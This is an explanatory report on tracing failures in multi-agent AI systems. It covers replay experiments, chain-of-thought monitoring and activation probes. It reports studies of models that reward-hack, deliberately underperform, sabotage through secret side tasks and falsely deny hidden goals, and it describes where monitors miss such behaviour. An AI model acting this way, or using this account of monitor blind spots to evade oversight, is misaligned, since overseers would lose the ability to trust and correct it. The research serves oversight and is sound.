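An error passes through many steps before it reaches the final report, and each step can look faulty. EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues, is meant to reconstruct the error's path. In the ministry's run, it would begin at agent 8's report, where the failure first becomes visible. A language model would identify which earlier steps each step took information from, and EMFA would follow these links backward from the report to the total, the six regional figures and the documents behind them. It would then follow the links forward and label each step by whether it introduced, passed on, changed or corrected an error. The labels would show that agent 3 introduced the error and agent 8 passed it on.

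Some failures involve loops, in which agents repeat an unresolved task without progress. In the AI Village case, four agents kept searching for a contact list that did not exist. EMFA looks for loops separately from these paths and picks the earliest step that started or sustained each loop. It takes at most two suspected steps from the paths and two from the loops. A model then judges which correction would have prevented the failure, but nobody runs the corrected version.

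Liao and colleagues tested EMFA on Who&When without telling it the correct answers to the tasks. It found the right step in 32.8% of the 58 Magentic-One failures and 50.0% of the 126 Captain-Agent failures. The best earlier method scored 29.3% and 45.6%, and random guessing scored 4.2% and 19.1%. EMFA found the right step in only two more Magentic-One failures than the best earlier method. Tests that removed parts of EMFA give stronger evidence for the approach. Removing the suspects that came from error paths cut step accuracy to 1.7% and 13.5%. Removing the suspects from loops cut it only slightly on the Magentic-One failures, to 31.0%, but to 33.3% on the Captain-Agent failures.

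Removing irrelevant text from the trace before a model analyses it also helps. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this filtering raised the best method's step accuracy by 8.1 points, to 50.0%, and its agent accuracy reached 72.3%.

Other researchers train a model specifically for this task, which requires many failures with known causes. *AgenTracer* produces them by replaying failed runs with changes and by planting errors in runs. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that represents each step together with the steps around it and the agent that performed it. The model processes earlier and later steps separately, because earlier steps help show whether a step is wrong and later ones show what it led to. On AgenTracer's data, it identified the responsible agent in 81.0% of failures and the faulty step in 63.3%, compared with 54.3% and 32.7%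 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without special training. But the test failures came from the same collection as the training failures, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the model would work on the ministry's system. When Jiang and colleagues used it to assist language models on unfamiliar data, the language models' step accuracy rose by at least 12.5 points.

### Re-running a failure with one change

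A person reading a trace can suspect that a particular step caused the failure, but showing that it did requires an experiment. *VERSE* (2026), which uses replays to improve the software around agents, finds that reading a trace identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it.

If people test a suspected step by correcting it and running everything again, the second run may take a different path for reasons unrelated to the correction, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures from three multi-agent systems. Complete re-runs reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Up to three fresh attempts repaired at most 6.9% of the failures, whether or not they included feedback on the failed answer.

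Their tool, SymTrace, records every reply from the model and the tools so that it can keep the earlier part of the run fixed. To test step 21, it would restart the ministry's system, check that each request matched the original, and answer it from the recording. At step 21, it would make the correction and let the agents continue with live models and tools. This kind of replay reproduced 81% of the failures, and a single targeted change repaired 20%.

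Some runs are impossible to replay exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) exactly replayed 70 of 94 runs by software agents. Most of the other 24 printed values that differ on every run, such as random tokens. In the ministry's system, web pages that have changed since the original run could also affect the live part of a replay.

Even an exact replay needs a control, since an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare two sets of replays from the same step:

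causal repair = success rate with the replacement action − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis use five replays for each rate. The agents in their test handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop, and a program checks the result. The 62 failed runs average 66 steps, about as long as the ministry's run. Thirteen recent models each read the failed runs and proposed one replacement action at one step. Grok 4.7 scored highest with 51.3 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest with 32.3, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, and without a control these recoveries would be attributed to the diagnosis.

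*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a similar standard, under which anyone who blames a step should actually run the changed version and also report a replay with nothing changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent repeat a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

A change can rescue a run even if it comes after the step where the error began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the document or correcting the refund would work. In the ministry's run, the staff could correct agent 3's figure or make agent 8 open the planning document before adding up. Either change would give 4 gigawatts, but only correcting agent 3's figure would remove the error where it began.

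Diagnosing a failure is also different from preventing it. In a second test, Canale and Soulis let models watch the same runs step by step and replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs but 30.6 when it intervened during them. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference.

### Why full traces are not enough

Early errors are hard to recognise because their effects appear late. A bad plan, for example, can look sensible until the work based on it fails. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues found the right step in 8% of failures that began in the first third of the run, compared with 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last.

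Many failures may also have no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failures by customer-service agents and found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of them, or 11.1%. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. By convention, such a failure is labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always choosing the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time, without reading anything. On failures where replay could confirm the decisive step, this rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Choosing the last step would also do badly on much of TraceElephant, where the decisive steps of Magentic-One and SWE-Agent are mostly early.

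Even when a failure has an identifiable cause, reasonable people may disagree about which step to blame. One analyst might blame agent 3 for misreading the document, and another might blame agent 1 for a vague instruction about what to count. TraceElephant counts only one answer as correct, so some of the 70% it marks wrong may be defensible. *Who&When Pro* avoids this problem by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error, which gives 12,326 failures with a known origin. But inserted errors may differ from those agents make on their own.

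The fault can also lie outside the agents' steps, for example in a badly written task or test. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes an investigating agent that runs code and tests in a sandbox to distinguish such defects from agents' mistakes. The best version of this agent agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with one another. Weaker models too often attributed agents' mistakes to the task.

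It is unclear how much better current models would do on TraceElephant. Zhu and Pu tested five models from 2026 on almost all of its traces, and the models found the right step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases. But Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters, which removed some of the input that mattered so much in Chen and colleagues' test, so the result doesn't show that the newer models are worse than GPT-4o. Two of the same models traced 97% of the errors to their origins in Zhu and Pu's artificial runs, where each run had exactly one planted fault and the trace contained everything needed to find it. Natural failures often don't meet those conditions.

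### The costs of recording everything

Full inputs take up a lot of space because each one repeats most of the previous one. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to an agent's context. Over eight steps, the agent produces or receives 16,000 tokens of new text, but a log of its full inputs holds 72,000. The failures in LongRCA, one of the benchmarks that *CoLFA* (2026) uses, average 156 steps. A single agent's log over that many steps would hold about 24 million tokens, of which only 312,000 would be new. An operator can avoid most of this repetition by storing each message once and listing, for every step, which messages the model received and in what order.

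Storing traces costs less than having people read them. Jiang and colleagues note that a person with the right knowledge often needs several minutes to tens of minutes to diagnose one failure, so staff with hundreds of runs need other ways to handle long traces. Replays cost even more because each one runs the model and the tools again. Canale and Soulis needed ten continuations to score a single diagnosis.

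Privacy is harder to deal with, because a full trace contains whatever users typed and whatever documents the agents opened, and may also reveal how a company's system works. Chen and colleagues avoided real users' data by running public tasks in a browser with no personal history. They then filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers, and inspected every trace before release. The ministry could not do the same, because its agents' real work might involve confidential project plans.

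Removing all the content would protect those plans but make the trace useless for finding faults. When Zhu and Pu blanked out the content of TraceElephant's traces and left only the structure, none of the five models identified any responsible component or decisive step. The ministry's operator could instead remove names and prices but keep the words that give each figure its meaning, such as "approved". It could also keep the full trace under restricted access for a limited time, so that investigators could read the planning document if someone later questioned the report.

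## Reading the models' written reasoning

A full trace shows that agent 3 opened a document listing 6 gigawatts of approved projects and then wrote "6 GW" into the shared file, but it may not show why. Agent 3 might have overlooked the words "1 GW in operation", or read them and decided that approved projects count. Clearer instructions would help if it misunderstood what to count, but perhaps not if it overlooked the words. Its chain of thought may contain the reason, though researchers disagree about how reliable such text is.

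### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token at a time. For each token, information passes up through a fixed number of layers, and nothing computed in a late layer can return to an earlier one. The model can send a result back to the early layers only by writing it down as a token, which becomes input to the first layer when the model produces the next one. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory.

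Suppose the planning document had listed 40 projects in different units, each with its own start date. To add up the ones in operation, agent 3 would have to convert each figure, check each date and keep a running total. If it couldn't do all that in one pass through its layers, it would have to write down intermediate results, which a reader could check.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud, where a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, from a propensity to do so, where it could manage without the text but writes it anyway. Monitoring that relies on propensity is less secure, because a change in training could remove the habit.

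Another reason to read the text is that developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for its chain of thought, so the chain of thought can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues give examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from necessity has limits. It shows that some of the information a model uses must be in the text, but not that people can understand this information or that it includes the incriminating part. A model could write out the harmless steps of a hard task and do the rest in its activations.

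On an easy task, the written reasoning may be only an after-the-fact account. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) describes a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025 between chain of thought as computation, which the model needs to reach its answer, and chain of thought as rationalisation, which the model writes to justify an answer it has already chosen. A rationalisation need not include the real reason for the answer. Agent 3 could have picked "6 GW" out of a one-line summary in a single pass, so any reasoning it wrote afterwards might be a rationalisation.

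### What a monitor reads, and what happens to a flag

Few people have time to read thousands of chains of thought, so the monitor is usually another language model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, governments and outside organisations already use AI monitors during training, testing and deployment.

Whoever sets up a monitor has to decide what it reads. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares three common choices, which would work out as follows for agent 3:

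| The monitor reads | What it would see | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | "The plan gives 6 GW for region 2" | That only 1 GW is in operation |
| Actions only | The document's text and the entry "6 GW" | Whether agent 3 misread the document or misunderstood the task |
| All messages | Both | Anything agent 3 did not write down |

In this case the actions alone would reveal the error. The reasoning matters more when good and bad motives would lead to the same action. For instance, a model that deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills gives the same wrong answers as a model that lacks those skills.

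A monitor's accuracy also depends heavily on how its question is worded. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR used OpenAI's o3 as the monitor and asked it whether another model had really solved a maths problem or had taken the answer from a planted clue. o3 saw the problem, the chain of thought and the output, but not the original prompt, because the clue in it would have given the answer away. METR revised the question's wording on a set of practice runs until o3 correctly cleared 99.95% of the honest ones, but on new runs this fell to 96.2%.

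Korbak and colleagues suggest that when a monitor flags something, the system could block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. The right choice depends partly on how often the monitor is wrong. A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful if the model can easily try again, but probably not if every flag goes to an official.

The ministry's operator could monitor actions without the developer's help. If it rents a hosted model, though, only the developer can read the raw reasoning, so the developer would have to monitor that reasoning and pass on any flags. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI already monitors the reasoning of its internal agents for misbehaviour, including reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

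### OpenAI's 24 test environments

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents the results of a study called *Monitoring Monitorability*, published that December. The study defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour. It measures this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three groups:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
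- Process tests use problems that have only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- Outcome-property tests concern something that researchers can measure in the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

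OpenAI scores the monitor by g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as a simple product:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of good runs that it clears. METR's monitor flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not, so its g-mean² would be 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. One that decides by coin toss scores 0.25. Ordinary accuracy can hide such failures, because a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate if 1% of runs are bad.

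A high score doesn't mean that most flags are right, because g-mean² doesn't depend on how common bad runs are. If 10 out of 10,000 runs were bad, a monitor with METR's error rates would flag about 10 bad runs and 380 good ones, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody knows which runs the hint influenced. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 20% of runs without a hint and in 80% of runs with a hint that suggests it. At least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of the wrong answers in the hinted runs are due to the hint. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 60% of all the wrong answers in the hinted runs, its true-positive rate is 60/75, or 0.8. With a true-negative rate of 0.9, its g-mean² is 0.72.

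OpenAI found that monitoring the chain of thought was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone in almost every setting. The monitor's score also rose faster with added computation when it could read the reasoning. Most of the leading models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and those that reasoned at greater length were usually easier to monitor. However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and researchers have since measured lower monitorability in newer ones.

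OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. An operator can therefore choose the smaller model and accept extra computation or slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". But OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, and one of them departed noticeably from the trend.

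Operators can also get more reasoning to read by asking a model follow-up questions. OpenAI asked its models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while their earlier reasoning was still in context. This helped the monitor, especially when the models had reasoned only briefly at first. The monitor gained more from the new reasoning than from the direct replies, which suggests that models' reasoning can contain information that their answers leave out. The ministry's developer could likewise ask agent 3 whether all 6 gigawatts are in operation, then read its reasoning.

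In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for computing g-mean², so that other developers could report comparable scores. They left out evaluations that use private or restricted data. The code also demonstrates how to run the tests, using made-up outputs in place of a real model's.

The release corrects a flaw in the original intervention tests. OpenAI had kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have an effect. But it ran each problem only 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and chance alone makes about half of all useless hints look effective. The new code uses 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and scores the monitor on the rest. This removed an apparent drop in monitorability late in one model's training. The test concerned deliberate underperformance, which the model had mostly stopped by then, so the monitor had been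 scored poorly for not detecting behavior that was mostly absent.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

The best-known evidence against trusting models' written reasoning comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint planted in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

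Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone does not explain a model's behaviour. They set four criteria for a faithful explanation, and agent 3's reasoning could fail any of them:

| Criterion | What it requires | How agent 3's reasoning could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each stated step affects the conclusion | It discusses the plan's date but would write "6 GW" whatever the date |
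| Causal dependence | The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning | It lists projects but really copies the total from a news article |
| Completeness | The text discloses every important cause | It never mentions treating "approved" as "built" |
| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards, such as logic | It counts one project twice |

They apply soundness less strictly than the other criteria, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. They ask for a record of only the causes that mattered, not of every internal computation.

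Models have failed to meet these criteria even in simple arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Researchers also gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

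Barez and colleagues trace the problem partly to the design of transformers, which process information along many paths at once. Written reasoning has to proceed one step at a time, so it can describe at most a few of these paths. A model asked for the square root of 144 may both recall the answer and calculate it. If so, deleting the calculation from its chain of thought doesn't change its answer. Much of the evidence for this account comes from smaller models.

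They also examined how much researchers rely on models' written reasoning. Of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought, 217 made claims that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate, though they also checked the medical papers by hand.

This evidence matters most when people choose a repair. If agent 3 wrote that the ministry's instructions were unclear when it had skipped a line, the staff would rewrite the instructions and the error could come back. Barez and colleagues worry similarly that engineers could fix the wrong fault in a self-driving car because its reasoning misreported what the car had detected. They still recommend using chains of thought for monitoring.

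### Evidence without a full account

A monitor only has to find a sign of the problem, so the model's written reasoning doesn't have to be complete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the working. For this reason, OpenAI measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring.

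METR tested the idea by making the clues harder. It replaced multiple-choice questions with maths problems whose whole-number answers a model can't easily guess. It used only problems the model had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plainly stated answer to puzzles buried in emails. METR counted a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model had at most a 1% chance of solving it without one.

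METR then asked whether the model had mentioned the clue or shown the main steps of working it out. A model that claimed to have seen "8 times 2" in a dream and then added 7 would pass, because a reader could follow its path to the answer. In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps. Even with the easiest clues, which models often used without admitting it, the monitor detected about 99% of the cases.

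These results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B are impressive, but the setting probably made detection easier. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues by default, so METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use them, and acknowledges that this could also have made them mention the clues more often. The problems were also too hard for the models, so a correct answer without any real working may have been suspicious in itself, a sign that would be missing if an agent misread one line of a planning document.

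Dhoot and colleagues looked for the same effect in eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could normally answer, with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When the hint was simple, every model followed it more often than chance. The rate at which models followed it without saying so was 3 percentage points above chance in the most open models and 38 points above chance in GPT-5.5. When the hint required a calculation, this rate fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but it almost always said so.

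The experiment can't show whether models ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out without writing out their reasoning, or because having to reason about the hints made them less likely to use them. Dhoot and colleagues also found that a task that is hard for one model can be easy for another. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but it raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. A developer therefore can't assume that a task that requires written reasoning from one model will require it from another.

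Researchers also dispute what a missing hint proves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many of these accounts are incomplete rather than false. They repeated each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, that chance was nearly 90% for one small model but below 50% for two others. When the hint was in the metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference. So incompleteness may explain some of the omissions, but hardly all of them. A monitor also has to judge the run that actually happened, and its reasoning may omit the hint even if other runs mention it.

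### Influences that hard tasks leave out

Even when a model needs its chain of thought, the text can omit something that affects the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to diagnose thyroid patients from 22 facts about each one. They removed one fact at a time and used at least a thousand runs to measure how the diagnoses changed. They then selected the cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing the patient correctly without written reasoning, so it could not have settled on the answer beforehand.

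In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either fact as a reason. Many repeated the patient's details at the start, but Bürger and colleagues counted a fact only if the model used it in its reasoning.

Bürger and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the model needed the text for other parts of the diagnosis and added the influence of sex at the end, in a single pass. They took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact where the model settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the original effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have come through the reasoning itself, perhaps as a slight push at many steps.

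Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when a behaviour requires many consecutive steps of thought. This would fit the results from METR and from Dhoot and colleagues, where models had to work out the harder clues before they could use them. But it remains a hypothesis, and Bürger and colleagues tested only harmless influences in models with up to 31 billion parameters.

Evidence for monitoring is thus strongest for behaviour that requires reasoning, such as decoding a clue or planning a deception. The evidence against it comes mainly from simple hints and from biases that a model can act on without thinking about them. A better monitor helps little in these cases. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a much stronger monitor improved two versions of the g-mean² score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. In a task where models learned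 to judge answers with a bias based on which model had written them, it caught no more cases than the weaker monitor, because the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias.

Agent 3's mistake is closer to these biases than to a planned deception. It could have taken "approved" to mean "built" in a single pass, so a chain of thought that never mentions the word is weak evidence that the word played no part. If several agents had conspired to inflate the national total while keeping the regional figures plausible, they would have needed to plan, and their reasoning would be a good place to look for evidence. But Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more important work. An agent with permission to delete the ministry's files could delete them without planning anything.

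## Reading the models' activations

Agent 3's written reasoning may never mention the word "approved", but its network still processed the word because the planning document was in its context. Anyone with access to the activations can look there for signs of what the network did with the word. For a hosted model, that means the developer or an auditor the developer gives white-box access.

A developer with a full text trace can compute the activations after the run by passing the same text through the same model. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, obtained the activations for their misuse detector from recorded text in this way. The developer therefore doesn't need to save the activations during the run, which would take a lot of space. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, has 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers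 per token. If each of the ministry's 64 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the activations would fill about 170 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

### Why a single unit seldom has a single meaning

A unit is one of the numbers in an activation. Most units respond to several unrelated things, so investigators usually cannot read one unit to track planning permission and another to track batteries. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap.

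Suppose a network uses two units to represent three concepts as directions: "approved" is (1, 0), "built" is (−0.5, 0.87) and "cancelled" is (−0.5, −0.87). A reading of −0.5 on the first unit could mean "built" or "cancelled", and telling which requires reading both units. If "built" and "cancelled" are active at once, they add up to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of "approved". Such collisions are rare as long as few concepts are active at the same time. A network with thousands of units has room for a very large number of directions that barely overlap.

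Researchers therefore look for directions, and they have several ways of finding them. For agent 3's mistake at step 21, the methods might give results like these:

| Method | What the investigator supplies | What might come back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of one property | A score of 0.9 for "counts unbuilt projects" |
| Sparse autoencoder | A token to examine | A list of active concepts, such as "planning permission" and "units of power" |
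| Attribution graph | The output to explain, such as "6" | A diagram of the concepts that led to it |
| Text description | A token, and perhaps a question | "Total storage capacity from an official plan" |

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the activation at one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (1.5, 0.5) gives a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82.

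To train a probe, researchers collect texts that have the property (ℓ = 1) and texts that lack it (ℓ = 0). They run the texts through the model, save the activations from one layer, and adjust w and b to minimise the average of

−ℓ log p − (1 − ℓ) log(1 − p)

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The model itself doesn't change.

A probe gives an investigator a score for each token, so it can indicate where in a long run a property appears. But someone has to choose the property in advance. A lie detector would not have flagged step 21, because agent 3's figure was an honest mistake. A probe trained to detect when an agent counts unbuilt projects might have flagged it, if someone at the developer had thought of that mistake and written examples of it. Probes are more practical for problems people expect, such as requests for help with hacking.

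The examples can also teach a probe the wrong property. If every example of the mistake contains the word "approved" and no other example does, the probe may simply detect the word. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same problem in lie detection. If the answer a model is told to give is also the true answer in every training example, a probe trained to detect the truth is equally a probe for the instructed answer. The difference matters only when the model is told to lie. Researchers may then conclude that the model has lost track of the truth, when their probe never measured truth separately from the instructed answer.

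### Probes in production

Google DeepMind uses probes in the public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the tests that informed this use. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations from short prompts and conversations, then tested them on material that differed from the training data. Some test prompts contained an attack hidden in hundreds of thousands of tokens of computer code.

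A standard linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a few harmful sentences in a very long prompt hardly change the result. Kramár and colleagues instead took weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and used the highest. The table gives percentages for both probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as a text monitor.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised by another model missed | False alarms on ordinary short prompts |
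|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 1.1 |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 0.3 |

The windowed probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the text monitors, because the model has already computed the activations. But it was much worse at catching disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues got their best results by having the probe classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Training on long prompts also fixed the averaging problem, but it cost 22 times as much.

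More recent probes have been more accurate than text monitors in some tests. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI built one for Beam, the company's model with 501 billion parameters. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a running summary of the conversation at each token. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of difficult but harmless validation runs, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the model Kimi K3. Running it on an extra graphics processor (GPU) slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%. However, a language model had labelled the passages, and the probe had an advantage because it had trained on labels from the same process, while the text monitor had to apply the policy without such training.

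Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested whether probes could detect sabotage by AI agents. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained statements that the model had reason to know were false, and trained probes on about 153,000 of them. They then gave agents a secret second task. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". With a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the share of steps flagged after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model than for Kimi K3, which read the text. Kimi K3 did not see the agents' reasoning in this test, so the result doesn't show that probes outperform monitors that read chains of thought.

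Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no reader could detect from the text. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. A probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 50% is no better than guessing. Across eight models with hidden goals, though, a simpler method did about as well. It asked the model whether it had been truthful and measured the probability it assigned to admitting a lie. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe.

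One of these models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. When its instructions described the user as a business customer, the probe flagged 94% of its false denials. When they described the user as being on the free tier, the probe flagged just 2% of the same denials, so an auditor who tested only the free tier would have missed almost all of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal when the user is on the free tier.

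False alarms are a particular problem for long runs. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, 47% of sound 64-step runs will have at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold can miss most of the real cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by agents under pressure, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

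### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without anyone naming them first. It approximates each activation x as a weighted sum of learned directions plus a remainder:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M + r

The dⱼ are the learned directions, each zⱼ measures how active its direction is, b is a constant and r is what the sum leaves out. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the method to satellite data, describes two steps. An encoder computes z = S(W_enc x + b_enc), where S sets all but a few entries to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions that remain. Training minimises the squared length of r. There are many more directions (M) than units, so concepts that share units can have separate entries.

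The directions have no names, so a person or a language model labels one by studying the passages in which it is most active and proposing a description, such as "planning permission". They then test whether the description predicts where the direction will be active in new text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label can pass this test even if it describes something that only correlates with the direction's real function.

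An investigator who applied a sparse autoencoder to the token "6" at step 21 would get a list of labelled concepts. If the list includes "not yet built", the network probably registered the distinction, and the ministry's staff can rule out the theory that agent 3 overlooked the words. If the concept is missing, they can conclude little, because the dictionary may have no direction for that idea, or the idea may be in the remainder.

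The remainder that a dictionary leaves unexplained can be large. Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35%. Variance is a squared quantity, so when 35% is unexplained, the remainder is typically about 0.6 times as long as the activation's distance from its average. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that papers use "dark matter" for several different measures of the remainder, so their figures are not comparable. It also cites tests on artificial data in which the method recovered common directions better than rare ones, which matters to anyone looking for an unusual fault.

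Even if a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations perfectly, its directions may not be the ones the network uses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a simple case, in which every activation lies along a single line. Infinitely many sparse autoencoders can then reconstruct the activations without error, and two of them can have active directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

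Training dictionaries for a large model takes a lot of work, because each one requires a great many activations and normally covers only one layer. Applying a trained dictionary takes little enough compute to do at every token. Language models have to write the labels, since the largest dictionaries need millions of them.

### Circuit tracing with attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to trace which active concepts produced a model's output. A list of active concepts doesn't show this. The researchers used the graphs to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way it describes.

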